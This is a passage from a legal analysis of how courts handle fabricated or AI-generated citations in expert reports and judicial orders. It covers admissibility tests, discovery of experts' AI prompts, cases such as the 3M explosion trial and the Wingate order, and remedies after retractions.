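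Robert Evans, a social scientist at Cardiff University, proposes a compromise in which judges would consider the scientific consensus at a revised admissibility hearing and use it to decide which experts may testify. Caudill and colleagues (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus*, also give that task to judges. This approach is better suited to a literature that may include fabricated papers, because someone would examine the sources before the jury heard the expert.

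### Which test copes better?

The answer depends on the kind of fabrication and on what the expert used it for.

| Kind of fabrication | Frye | Daubert and Rule 702 | Cheng's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent source | Poor if the method is already accepted, though New York can examine foundation | Best, because the source supplies no facts or data | Fair if an opponent exposes it |
| Misdescribed source | Poor in Illinois, better in New York | Best, because the judge can compare the source with the opinion | Fair if other experts correct it |
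| Fabricated study supporting a new method | Best, because a few papers are not a consensus | Fair, but the study may also supply a false test and error rate | Good if independent scientists have considered the method |
| Fabricated study used with an accepted method | Poor | Poor unless someone has a specific reason to doubt it | Good with many other studies, poor with none |

Rule 702 works better than Frye against nonexistent and misdescribed sources because it requires the judge to consider an expert's data as well as her method. Frye works better against a small group of people who invent a technique and publish false research to support it. Most of the invented references courts have seen so far were in reports by experts who used ordinary methods, so Rule 702's advantage probably matters more in practice.

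A New York lawyer who finds a nonexistent study in an expert's report should challenge the opinion's foundation as well as the method's general acceptance, because a challenge under Frye alone could fail even if the judge agreed that the study was invented.

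## What must experts and the lawyers who hire them check and disclose?

An expert must check every source she cites, whatever software she used, and the lawyer who files her report should at least ask how she prepared it. No federal rule requires her to disclose that she used AI. But in November 2026 a federal judge in Connecticut ordered one side to disclose the prompts used to help choose which documents its expert read. At a Texas trial that summer, the plaintiffs used an expert's prompts against the company that had hired him.

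### From the literature search to the signature

The toxicologist in the solvent case can let a chatbot suggest articles, but it may leave out relevant studies as well as invent some. If she asks for studies showing that the solvent causes kidney disease, it may return three real ones and omit nine that found no effect. She should therefore also search an index such as PubMed in neutral terms, and keep a record of both searches. The UK's Expert Witness Institute tells experts to be "cautious" about citing an article they haven't read (Mosby, 2026, *Why you must verify AI-generated content in your expert report*). That advice is too mild when an article supports her conclusion, because she has to read any such article.

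She also needs to know what she may give the tool. Courts often issue protective orders that restrict who can see the parties' confidential files. On 2 December 2026, a magistrate judge in Kansas ruled that a man representing himself against Airbnb had breached such an order. He had given an AI agent access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files without first certifying the security safeguards the order required (Rob Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*). He argued that he had uploaded nothing, because the files stayed on his own drive. A toxicologist who lets an agent read the plaintiff's medical records could make the same mistake.

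An expert may use a tool to improve the sentences in her report, but the reasoning has to be hers. The expert in *Celsius* testified that his report would have taken people more than 1,000 hours to write, and he took longer to read it than the software took to produce it. Judges objected to borrowed reasoning before chatbots, too. The Drug and Device Law Blog cites *Shoraka v. Bank of America* (2023), in which a judge excluded a report that consisted almost entirely of paragraphs pasted from websites.

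The trouble in *Concord* came from using a chatbot to format references, which can seem like the safest job to give one. The judge's standing order already required a certification that the lead trial lawyer had personally verified the accuracy of AI-generated content, and Anthropic's lawyers had neither verified it nor certified that they had. Reference-management software is usually safer because it copies details from a database instead of composing them, though it can import a bad entry. However the list is formatted, the expert should compare it with the articles after the last edit.

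Finally, the expert signs her declaration or report. She signs a declaration filed in court under penalty of perjury, while a report for trial needs only a signature, although she will probably have to swear to its contents later. An honest mistake is not perjury, because perjury requires a statement the witness does not believe. But a court can still exclude her testimony because of the mistake, as happened in *Kohls*.

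### What the lawyer has to ask

In *Kohls*, Judge Provinzino accepted that the attorney general's office had not known about the fake citations, but she suggested that a reasonable inquiry under Rule 11 "may now require attorneys to ask their witnesses whether they have used AI" and what they did to verify the results. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorneys May Have to Ask Expert Witnesses Whether They Have Used AI* reprints the passage. Her suggestion was not a holding, and she did not find that the lawyers had violated the rule or sanction them.

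Brewster, in *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence*, nonetheless considers it a significant shift, because courts have traditionally let lawyers rely on an expert's opinion without much checking. Brewster thinks lawyers should ask experts about AI and check that each citation exists and is accurate, but not by using another chatbot, which may repeat the error. A second expert could do the checking for clients who can afford one, but might misuse AI as well. Brewster also recommends that the expert's contract say which uses of AI are allowed and what happens if the expert breaks the terms.

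Rule 11 expressly excludes the disclosures that parties make to each other before trial. Hancock's declaration went directly to the judge, so the rule covered it. A trial expert's report usually goes to the opposing lawyers first, and Rule 11 probably does not cover it until someone files it with a motion. Rule 26(g), which requires lawyers to vouch for other papers they exchange, does not list expert reports.

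Legal ethics rules partly fill this gap. A lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the non-lawyers she employs act in line with her own duties, and Brewster applies this to experts. If she learns that her witness has given false evidence on a material point, she must take steps to correct it, which can include telling the court.

The most useful question a lawyer can ask an expert is whether he has opened every source in his report. She should ask even if he says he never uses AI, because he may have copied a nonexistent reference from a published paper.

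### What the report must disclose

Rule 26(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what an expert hired for a lawsuit must put in her report. Two of its requirements bear on AI. She must give a complete statement of her opinions and "the basis and reasons for them", and she must disclose "the facts or data considered" in forming them.

"Considered" is broader than "relied on". If the toxicologist read a study that found no kidney disease and decided to ignore it, she still considered it. A chatbot's summary of that study contains facts, so there is a good argument that she must disclose the summary if she read it while forming her opinion. A prompt that only asks for shorter sentences contains no facts about the solvent and has little to do with the basis of her opinion.

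The same rule protects drafts of the report, in any form, and most communications between an expert and the lawyers who hired her. Rule-makers added these protections in 2010, long before anyone used chatbots to draft reports. Text that a chatbot writes for the report might count as a draft. The expert's conversation with the chatbot is not a communication with a lawyer, so the second protection does not cover it.

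### Can the other side get the prompts?

The leading case is an environmental lawsuit that the Conservation Law Foundation (CLF) brought against Shell and other companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. CLF hired the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes as an expert. The companies had handed over many documents, and her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find those worth reading. Oreskes testified that she had used "AI as a sieve", according to Twigger (2026), in *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures*.

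In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to produce the AI prompts Shell had sought. He reasoned that an expert's methodology is open to discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial), and that Oreskes's methodology included the way she narrowed down the documents. *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery* (Volokh, 2026) reproduces the text, which limits the ruling to "the facts of this case". The order was a short docket entry with no written opinion, according to ACEDS, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence.

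Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes several objections by CLF. CLF argued that Farrish should have applied the narrower duty to disclose "facts or data", not the general test of relevance. It also relied on an agreement between the parties that shielded experts' "notes, drafts, or communications", though Farrish had found that the agreement did not clearly cover prompts. Shell replied that AI "is not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules", as eDiscovery Today's *Enviro Group Can't Delay* (2026) reports.

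In November 2026, District Judge Vernon Oliver rejected all of CLF's objections. He also strengthened the order by adding that the prompts the expert's team used to choose her documents were part of "the basis" for her opinions, so they belonged in the report from the start, whether or not Shell asked for them. He gave CLF until 18 December to comply.

Compliance may be difficult. CLF told Shell in August 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts, and later argued that the order would make it disclose material that does not exist (E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*). Farrish doubted that nothing was left, because Kaurov had mentioned prompts in his own declaration. An expert can avoid this dispute by saving each AI conversation as it happens.

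Oliver's reasoning should also apply to scientific literature. If a chatbot chose the 40 studies that the toxicologist read, her opinion depends on that choice, and the prompt may show whether she asked for all the evidence or only the helpful part. The reasoning applies less well to a prompt that only corrected her punctuation. But this is one trial judge's decision, and judges elsewhere do not have to follow it. There is little other guidance. In May 2026, Charlotin's database of rulings on disclosing conversations with AI held nine decisions, most of which do not concern experts.

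Mayer Brown warned before Oliver's ruling that parties could face demands for every discarded prompt and chat log. The concern about cost is fair, particularly when an expert has rephrased a question fifty times. Judges can limit the cost by ordering disclosure of only the conversations that affected which evidence the expert saw or how she reasoned.

### The 3M trial

Such logs reached a jury in a Texas case against 3M. In January 2020, gas leaked from a hose at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston and exploded, killing three people. Survivors and neighbours sued the factory's owner and 3M, alleging that 3M had not properly serviced the gas detection system. 3M paid Autenrieth, of Knighthawk Engineering, $90,000 for a 30-page report, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026).

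Before trial, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed a five-page document called a "citation overlay" that looked machine-written. The lawyers paused Autenrieth's deposition for three hours while he collected his ChatGPT records, and he returned with 350 pages.

Those records establish what Autenrieth asked ChatGPT. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) quotes his request for "an exceptional expert witness report defending the standard of care at 3M" from the court documents. He also told ChatGPT to show that the company bore no fault, and he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?" The plaintiffs' lawyers say ChatGPT wrote more than 80% of the report, according to CBS News, but the prompts alone cannot prove this because they do not show how much Autenrieth rewrote.

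The question about the pictures may be the most harmful of the three. An expert has to be qualified by knowledge or experience, and even if this expert's sources were real, a juror could reasonably wonder why a specialist needed a chatbot to identify the equipment. He might have an innocent explanation, such as that he was testing the software.

3M then tried to disqualify its own expert, and the plaintiffs called him to the stand. In August 2026 the jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors, according to *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' law firm, Arnold & Itkin. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal.

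The prompts can't have helped 3M, but nobody can tell from the verdict how much they hurt it. Other juries have heard claims about the same explosion and disagreed with one another. One cleared 3M in May 2026 and blamed Watson Grinding alone (Casady, 2026, *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial*). Plagiarism Today mentions two other verdicts that held 3M partly responsible.

### Ontario, New South Wales and England

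Some courts outside the United States have written rules specifically for experts, and they have chosen different things to regulate.

Since December 2024, Ontario's Rules of Civil Procedure have required experts to certify that they are satisfied that the authorities, documents and records they refer to in their reports are authentic. The duty applies whether or not the expert used AI, so it would cover a nonexistent study copied from someone else's reference list. It does not directly address a real study that the expert describes wrongly, and a fabricated study in a genuine journal would probably meet the requirement because the article itself is authentic.

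The Supreme Court of New South Wales's practice note on generative AI, in force since February 2025, bars experts from using it to draft or prepare any part of a report without the court's permission. If the court agrees, the report must identify the parts that involved AI and the program and version. The expert must also keep records of how she used it, such as her prompts, and attach them to the report. That would have prevented the dispute over Oreskes's missing prompts. But an expert can follow these rules and still cite a paper she has never opened, and the rules don't make secret AI use easier to detect.

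England and Wales may adopt a lighter rule. Experts there must already give details of the literature they relied on. In 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, consulted on a proposal to make experts also confirm that their reports identify and explain any use of AI, apart from administrative uses such as transcription. Experts would not need permission before using AI.

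The three approaches would have applied differently to Hancock's declaration. In New South Wales, he would have needed permission before using GPT-4o to draft any of it. Under the English proposal, he would have had to explain that GPT-4o had turned his notes into paragraphs, which he could have done truthfully without noticing the fake references. Only Ontario's certificate would have covered the references themselves. He might have signed it as carelessly as he signed his declaration, but it might also have prompted him to use the citation-checking software he already had.

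### Should experts have to disclose that they used AI?

The argument for a general duty to disclose is that opponents have limited time and need to know where to look. In all four decided cases on experts' false citations, the other side found the errors. If experts had to disclose chatbot use, a poor plaintiff facing five reports might check only the two that involved it. Disclosure would also encourage experts to save their prompts, which the expert in *Matter of Weber* could not remember.

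However, a bare statement that an expert used AI does not distinguish the witness in *Ferlito*, who consulted ChatGPT after finishing his report, from the one in *Celsius*, whose software wrote the entire report. Jurors might distrust both, which would give careful experts a reason to avoid useful tools and careless experts a reason not to disclose them. Word processors and search engines also contain AI now, so nearly every report might soon carry the same notice, and opponents would learn nothing from it.

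More basically, disclosing AI use does not prove that anyone checked its output. An expert can truthfully write "I used ChatGPT to find literature" above a list of ten nonexistent articles. In June 2026, Connecticut's state judges instead required lawyers and people representing themselves to verify any citations and evidence that AI produced, or risk losing the case (Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*).

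Every expert should sign a certificate about sources, which on balance is worth more than a disclosure of AI use. It also makes sense for experts to disclose AI tools that chose their evidence or contributed to their reasoning, but not tools that only corrected their spelling. Oliver's ruling suggests that federal experts may already have to disclose tools that chose their evidence.

### How to check one cited study

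Suppose the toxicologist's lawyer wants to check the 2019 study of 4,000 aircraft mechanics before serving the report. A paralegal can do the first, second and fourth steps, but the toxicologist has to do the third herself.

1. **Find the article at its source.** Take the citation from the final version of the report and look up the volume and page on the journal's own website. An entry in Google Scholar is not enough. If the article is missing, ask the toxicologist for her copy.
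2. **Compare every detail.** Check the title, all the authors, the journal, the year and the page numbers against the article's first page. A working link is no substitute for this, as *Concord* showed.
3. **Find the supporting passage.** Read the article and mark the sentence or table behind the claim that exposure doubles the risk. Confirm that the study concerned this solvent, this disease and a comparable level of exposure.
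4. **Look for a retraction or correction.** Check the journal's page and the Retraction Watch Database, and read any notice.
5. **Look harder if the opinion depends on it.** Find out whether the authors work where they say they do, whether an independent team found something similar, and whether the authors will share their data.
6. **Keep a record.** Save the article with the marked passage, the date and the name of whoever checked it, and repeat the second step if anybody edits the reference list.

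If the first two steps take five minutes per reference, completing them for a report with 100 references takes a little over eight hours. That would cost about $4,000 at the $475 an hour that 3M's expert charged, and less if a paralegal did it. Reading the studies takes much longer, so the toxicologist should start with the few that are essential to her conclusion.

If a study turns out not to exist, the expert should remove it and every statement that depended on it, then decide whether she still holds the opinion. If the lawyer has already served the report, the expert has to correct it and should tell the other side before the deposition.

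## Can judges find facts safely when nobody has checked the sources?

A judge can safely check whether a cited source exists if she tells the parties what she found, but she can't safely decide alone whether a real study is sound. American courts rely mainly on the parties to expose bad evidence, so a judge may get no help when one side is absent, poor or careless. Judges and their staff have also put invented material into court orders.

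### When the opponent does not look

The adversary system leaves checking sources to the party with the most to gain from it. If the toxicologist in the solvent case cites a nonexistent study, the solvent maker can read her report before trial, question her under oath, hire its own toxicologist and ask the judge to exclude her testimony.

Many litigants can't check the cited sources. People without lawyers filed 49% of the appeals in the Ninth Circuit last year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. Even a party with a lawyer may not be able to afford the checking. Spending $4,000 to check a long reference list is hard to justify in a dispute over $10,000.

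When a party does not respond to a motion for summary judgment, Rule 56(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge treat the other side's facts as undisputed, although she must still decide whether those facts are enough to win. Both sides may also rely on the same false source. If the solvent maker's expert cites the study of 4,000 mechanics to argue that only heavy exposure is harmful, neither side has a reason to ask whether the mechanics existed. A judge also can't assume that one side's lawyers will catch the other's AI errors. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports on a judge who removed lawyers after discovering that both sides had used AI.

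A lawyer may also not check the sources. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota case, a company was pursuing Morgan Wright over an unpaid judgment in a long-running tenancy dispute. Wright's lawyer, Frederic Knaak, asked the court to send the matter to arbitration, in a brief that AI had drafted and he had not checked. Judge Laurie Miller looked up the main cases only after holding a hearing on the request, to see whether she agreed with the lawyers' reading of them, and found that several did not exist.

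Miller ordered Knaak to explain himself and asked the company's lawyer, John Braun, why he had said nothing. According to Hennepin County District Court's *Order on Rule 11 Sanctions and Referral to Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board*, issued in November 2025, Braun admitted that he had not reviewed his opponent's cases because he thought he had the winning argument. He did win, as Miller had already refused arbitration because the agreement did not cover the dispute. A lawyer who expects to win saves his client money by not checking his opponent's cases, but the judge then has to find the fake ones herself.

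Miller wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense" against fictional cases. She penalized Knaak but not Braun, who had cited nothing false. She reminded both lawyers, however, that they must do a basic check of each other's citations. That duty is hard to enforce because Rule 11 covers what a lawyer files, not a failure to notice someone else's false citations.

### What a judge may look up

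Nobody doubted that Miller could look up the cases, because finding the law is a judge's job. Scientific studies are different because parties offer them to prove facts. The American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct, which most states have adopted in some form, forbids judges to investigate the facts of a case independently. A comment to the code extends the ban to online research. The main exception is for facts of which a judge may take judicial notice.

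Judicial notice allows a judge to accept a fact without evidence. Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence permits it when a fact is not open to reasonable dispute, either because people in the court's area generally know it or because anyone can readily confirm it from a source "whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned". A judge can take notice without being asked, but the parties are entitled to be heard, even if they learn about it only afterwards. In a civil case the jury must accept the noticed fact as conclusive, so the standard has to be strict.

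For the toxicologist's 2019 study, the rule would probably work like this:

| Question | Could the judge take judicial notice? |
|---|---|
| Is the article on the cited page of the journal? | Yes, if the journal's own website shows what is on that page |
| Has the journal retracted it? | Yes, but only of the fact that the journal published a notice, not of every accusation in it |
| Did the 4,000 mechanics exist? | No, because no reference work could settle it |
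| Does the solvent double the risk of kidney disease? | No, because the experts disagree about it |

Judicial notice works well against nonexistent sources but poorly against fabricated studies. A judge who finds a different article on the cited page still can't take judicial notice that the study appears nowhere else, because the toxicologist who cited it may have miscopied the volume number.

Rule 104(a) frees a judge who is deciding admissibility from most of the evidence rules, but not from the ethics rules. It is unclear whether looking up an expert's reference counts as the kind of factual investigation those ethics rules restrict. A judge can avoid the question by ordering the proponent to file copies of the studies that matter. She should still compare the copies with the versions on the journals' websites, because the lawyers in *Mata* responded to a similar order by filing opinions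 that ChatGPT had written.

### General facts about the world

Rule 201 covers only adjudicative facts, the facts of the particular dispute, such as how much solvent the aircraft-parts cleaner breathed in. It does not cover legislative facts, the general facts that help a judge decide what the law should be. The law professor Kenneth Culp Davis drew this distinction in 1942. A judge deciding whether a prison program is constitutional, for example, may want to know how often released prisoners reoffend. She can take the answer from a brief or from her own reading, even if it is open to dispute, and no evidence rule requires her to warn the parties.

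*McKune v. Lile* (2002) shows how an unsupported figure can get into the law. Four Supreme Court justices wrote that the reoffending rate of untreated sex offenders was estimated to be as high as 80%. In 2015, Ira and Tara Ellman traced the figure through a Justice Department manual to a 1986 article in the magazine *Psychology Today*, which gave no evidence for it. By then, many lower courts had repeated the claim that such offenders reoffend at very high rates. A nonexistent study cited in an amicus brief (filed by someone who is not a party to the case) could spread just as far, and no expert would have to answer questions about it.

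The two kinds of fact are also hard to separate. Whether the solvent can cause kidney disease is a general question with the same answer in every lawsuit. But the answer may also decide this lawsuit, so the parties need a chance to contest it with evidence. A judge who called it a legislative fact and settled it from her own reading would bypass both Rule 201 and the jury.

### For and against independent research

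Seventh Circuit judge Richard Posner tested the limits of a judge's own research in *Rowe v. Gibson* (2015). Jeffrey Rowe, an Indiana prisoner without a lawyer, complained that staff gave him Zantac for his acid reflux at the wrong times of day. A prison doctor, one of the defendants, swore that the timing did not matter, and Rowe had no expert to contradict him. The trial judge ended the claim. Posner read about the drug on medical websites, including the Mayo Clinic's, found advice that contradicted the doctor, and revived the case. He used the websites to show that there was a real dispute for a trial to resolve, and did not treat them as conclusive.

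Posner thought it would be cruel to insist on adversary procedure when one side had no practical way to get evidence. Judge David Hamilton dissented, arguing that an appeals court should not reverse a decision based on its own medical research, which neither side had seen or been able to answer. Judge Ilana Rovner agreed with the result but thought Rowe's own account of his pain was enough to reach it without the websites.

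Edward Cheng, who proposed the consensus rule, also argued in a 2007 article that judges facing unfamiliar science should go to the library and read about it, because training courses and outside help had not done enough. A judge will probably be better at deciding whether a method is reliable if she understands it.

Hamilton's objection has become stronger since 2015. A judge who searches for studies may now find fabricated ones or be misled by a chatbot's summary, and nobody can cross-examine her about it. She may also stop searching when she finds a paper that supports her first impression. When Judge Schopf asked Copilot to do the calculation in *Matter of Weber*, he at least described the test in his ruling, so the parties could see what he had done.

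Both sides have a point, but their arguments are mostly about judges who look for new evidence. Opening an article that a party has already cited carries much less risk, because it adds nothing to the case except what the party claimed was there. Miller's procedure would work for cited studies as well as cited cases. She named the sources she could not find, gave the lawyers nine days' notice of a hearing, and heard their explanations before deciding on a penalty.

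### Experts appointed by the court

A judge who needs help with the science itself can appoint an expert under Rule 706. She asks the parties for objections and nominations, chooses someone who agrees to serve, and sets out the expert's duties. The expert reports any findings to the parties, who can depose the expert and cross-examine them at trial. Both sides can therefore challenge what the judge learns, which avoids the main defect of private research.

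In 1996, Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to review the evidence that silicone breast implants caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. They reported about two years later that the research did not support the link. A similar panel would have a good chance of noticing that the study of 4,000 mechanics conflicted with other research, or that nobody in the field had heard of its authors. But it would be no better able than anyone else to prove that the mechanics did not exist, unless the judge ordered someone to produce the records.

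Judges rarely use the rule. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, about four in five responding judges had never appointed an expert. In most civil cases the parties have to pay the appointed expert, which is a problem when the judge needs help because one party can't afford an expert. A smaller assignment would often be enough. A science librarian could look up the ten references in *Valsartan* in a few hours, and the judge could charge the cost to the party whose expert cited them.

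### Invented material in judges' own orders

In 2025, two federal judges withdrew error-filled rulings after lawyers complained. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion on 30 June in *In re CorMedix*, a lawsuit by investors, and on 22 July defence lawyers wrote to him about its mistakes. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an order on 20 July that temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges, and the state's lawyers objected two days later. The errors in the two rulings included misquoted state law, references to people who had no part in the case, and fake quotations attributed to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

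The committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, asked both judges whether they had used AI. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers had an unwritten ban on this, which he had since put in writing. Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to compile information from the court file. Both judges said staff had released an early draft before the usual review, which included checking citations. Neals called the episode "unforeseeable". That is hard to accept two years after *Mata*, although he may have meant only that he had no reason to suspect this intern.

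Wingate's order was more alarming for anyone who relies on judges to find facts, because much of the fabricated material in it was evidence. The Fifth Circuit said the order relied on sworn declarations from four people who "do not appear in the record at all and may not even exist". Rob Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that the appeal court also found that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the lawsuit, quoted four phrases that are not in the law, and stated without evidence that three colleges had already cancelled programs.

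Wingate replaced the order and removed the original from public view, saying he did not want anyone to cite it. He called the errors "clerical" and said he meant a failure to confirm information rather than a flaw in the core legal reasoning. But the replacement still cited a Fourth Circuit case that does not exist, and the news site Mississippi Today questioned that citation the same month. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit set aside the longer-lasting injunction he later issued, partly because it thought he had misread Supreme Court decisions. It sent the case to another judge without deciding whether the law was constitutional. The state can enforce the law in the meantime, according to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*.

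Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and his staff attach a printed copy of each cited case. Printing the cases should expose any that don't exist, but it would not have exposed the invented declarations. A clerk could catch those only by comparing each factual statement with the court file.

In Georgia, the false citations probably came from a lawyer. Sufyan Esaam divorced Nimat Shahid in 2022. He gave notice by publication, a method for spouses who can't be found, so nobody contested the divorce. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, later asked the court to reopen it, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. A trial judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases.

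Both fake cases in the trial court's order had already appeared in a filing by Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, who also appeared to have prepared the order, according to the Georgia Court of Appeals' *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025). The appeals judges suspected AI but made no finding about who or what had put the cases into the order. Judge Yolanda Parker-Smith signed it in May 2024, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported. State judges often ask lawyers to prepare orders for them, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025). This saves time, but it also means that fake cases in a lawyer's brief can end up in the judge's ruling if nobody checks them.

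Shahid nearly lost the appeal because she had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without one, an appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The appeal court held that the two fake cases overcame that presumption, and ordered a new hearing. Someone who could not afford to appeal would still have been bound by the trial judge's order.

### What guidance judges have

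The federal courts' AI task force issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, just over a week after the complaints about Neals and Wingate. The guidance is unpublished, but the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) described it in a letter to Grassley. The guidance cautions judges against letting AI decide cases or perform other core judicial functions, and recommends that they independently verify everything it produces. Under the guidance, judges remain accountable for work done with AI and should consider whether to disclose its use, though nothing in the letter suggests that they must.

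These are recommendations, and each of the 94 federal districts sets its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). The task force has prepared 30 recommendations and expects to present more within the next year, InternetUA reports. California has gone further, with a rule that required every state court to ban generative AI or adopt a policy on it by 15 December 2025, according to Hill's *Rule and Standard for Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court-Related Work* (2025). The rule covers judges only for tasks outside deciding cases, and a separate advisory standard covers their use of AI in deciding them.

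The best evidence on how judges use AI comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), which reports a December 2025 email survey of a random sample of 502 federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, 38.4% had never used any of the listed AI tools in their work, while 22.4% used at least one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common purpose, and judges preferred tools built into services such as Westlaw to general chatbots.

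With 112 replies, the 38.4% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Nonresponse adds more uncertainty, because nearly four in five judges did not answer, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI or willing to admit using it. Only six appeal judges replied.

The judges' answers about supervising AI are more worrying than their answers about using it. About a third allow AI in their chambers, a fifth formally prohibit it, and a quarter have no official policy. Almost half said their court administration had not offered them training. A policy isn't enough by itself, as Neals's ban shows, but clerks can't follow a policy they have never heard of.

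The National Center for State Courts interviewed 13 judges who had taken up AI early. Several compared it to an intern and gave it only questions to which they already knew the general answer, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. That is a sensible limit for familiar points of law, but it helps little in a dispute about toxicology, where the judge usually doesn't know the answer and would have trouble noticing a false one.

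### When the literature changes after the ruling

A judge can check every source and still rely on a study that a journal later withdraws. In the best-known recent example, which involved no AI, Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk of Texas suspended the Food and Drug Administration's approval of the abortion drug mifepristone in April 2023. He cited two articles by James Studnicki and colleagues that used real insurance records to study emergency-room visits and hospital admissions after abortions. He relied on them partly to show that the doctors and medical groups challenging the drug had standing, meaning enough of a stake to sue.

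In February 2024 the publisher, Sage, retracted both articles and a third by the same team. It cited undeclared ties to anti-abortion groups and a peer reviewer with a similar connection. It also said outside experts had found serious errors in the methods and analysis. The authors rejected the criticisms and took legal action against Sage.

The retractions did not cancel Kacsmaryk's ruling, because a court order stays in force until a judge changes it. The Supreme Court had already put the ruling on hold, and in June 2024 it decided unanimously that the challengers lacked standing. It rejected their legal theories of how the drug's availability harmed them and did not rely on the retractions. The government therefore never had to ask a court to reconsider the ruling because of the withdrawn studies.

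Such a request would have been fairly easy to make, because Kacsmaryk's order was preliminary and judges can revise preliminary orders at any time before final judgment. Reopening a final judgment is much harder. Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows it for newly discovered evidence, but only if the party could not have found the evidence earlier with reasonable diligence and the evidence would probably have changed the result. The party has at most one year from the judgment to file. Sage retracted the articles ten months after Kacsmaryk's ruling, so if that ruling had been final, the government would have had about two months left. It would also have had to address his other reasons, several of which were purely legal.

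Suppose the aircraft-parts cleaner wins her case, and the journal retracts the study of 4,000 mechanics eight months later. The solvent maker still has four months to ask the court to set aside the judgment. It should base its request on the fact that the mechanics never existed, since many courts require new evidence to concern facts that were already true at the time of trial, and the retraction came later. It would also have to explain why it did not discover the fabrication earlier. If the retraction takes 18 months, the deadline has passed, and judges don't let parties avoid it by using the rule's catch-all ground for "any other reason".

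Courts can set aside a judgment for fraud on the court no matter how old the judgment is. In *Hazel-Atlas Glass Co. v. Hartford-Empire Co.* (1944), the Supreme Court set aside a patent judgment that was twelve years old. People working for Hartford, including a lawyer, had written an article praising its glass-making machine and arranged for a trade journal to publish it under the name of a union president. An appeal court had quoted the article when it upheld the patent. Hazel-Atlas's lawyers had heard rumours about who really wrote it but had not pursued them. The Supreme Court ruled for Hazel-Atlas anyway because the fraud had harmed the courts as well as the company.

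That remedy would cover a party whose lawyers commissioned a fake study for use in a lawsuit. It would probably not help the solvent maker, because the cleaner's toxicologist and lawyers believed the study, and the person who invented the mechanics had nothing to do with the case. The one-year limit has a good purpose, which is to protect winners from endless litigation. But a retraction can take far longer than a year, as it did for the Alzheimer's paper in *Nature*, so evidence of fabrication will often come too late.

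Some states give convicted prisoners more time. Since 2013, a Texas law has let them challenge a conviction when new scientific evidence contradicts what the prosecution relied on at trial, if the new evidence would probably have prevented the conviction. Losing parties in civil cases have no general equivalent.

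## Which rules and checks would catch fabricated sources?

Requiring experts to file each important article with the supporting passage marked would expose most nonexistent and misdescribed sources. Software that looks up references can do part of this checking with little effort, although most of its warnings may be false when fakes are rare. Neither the requirement nor the software would expose a fabricated study in a genuine journal. Rule 707, the best-known federal proposal on AI evidence, would not help with any of these three problems when an expert testifies.

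### What proposed Rule 707 would do

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges, lawyers and academics that drafts changes to the federal rules, began studying AI in 2023. It worried, among other things, that a party could offer a program's conclusion without an expert. Suppose a police officer runs a face-recognition program and testifies that it matched the defendant to a photograph. A human examiner who compared the faces would have to satisfy Rule 702. The officer only ran the program and can't explain how it works, so it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies to the officer's testimony.

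The version that the committee published for comment in August 2025 was two sentences long. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2025) explains that the first sentence covered machine-generated evidence "offered without an expert witness" that would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met that rule's requirements. The second sentence exempted "the output of simple scientific instruments". Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee.

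### Objections to the rule

The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and had received 59 written comments when the comment period closed on 16 February. Only three supported the rule without reservation, while 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

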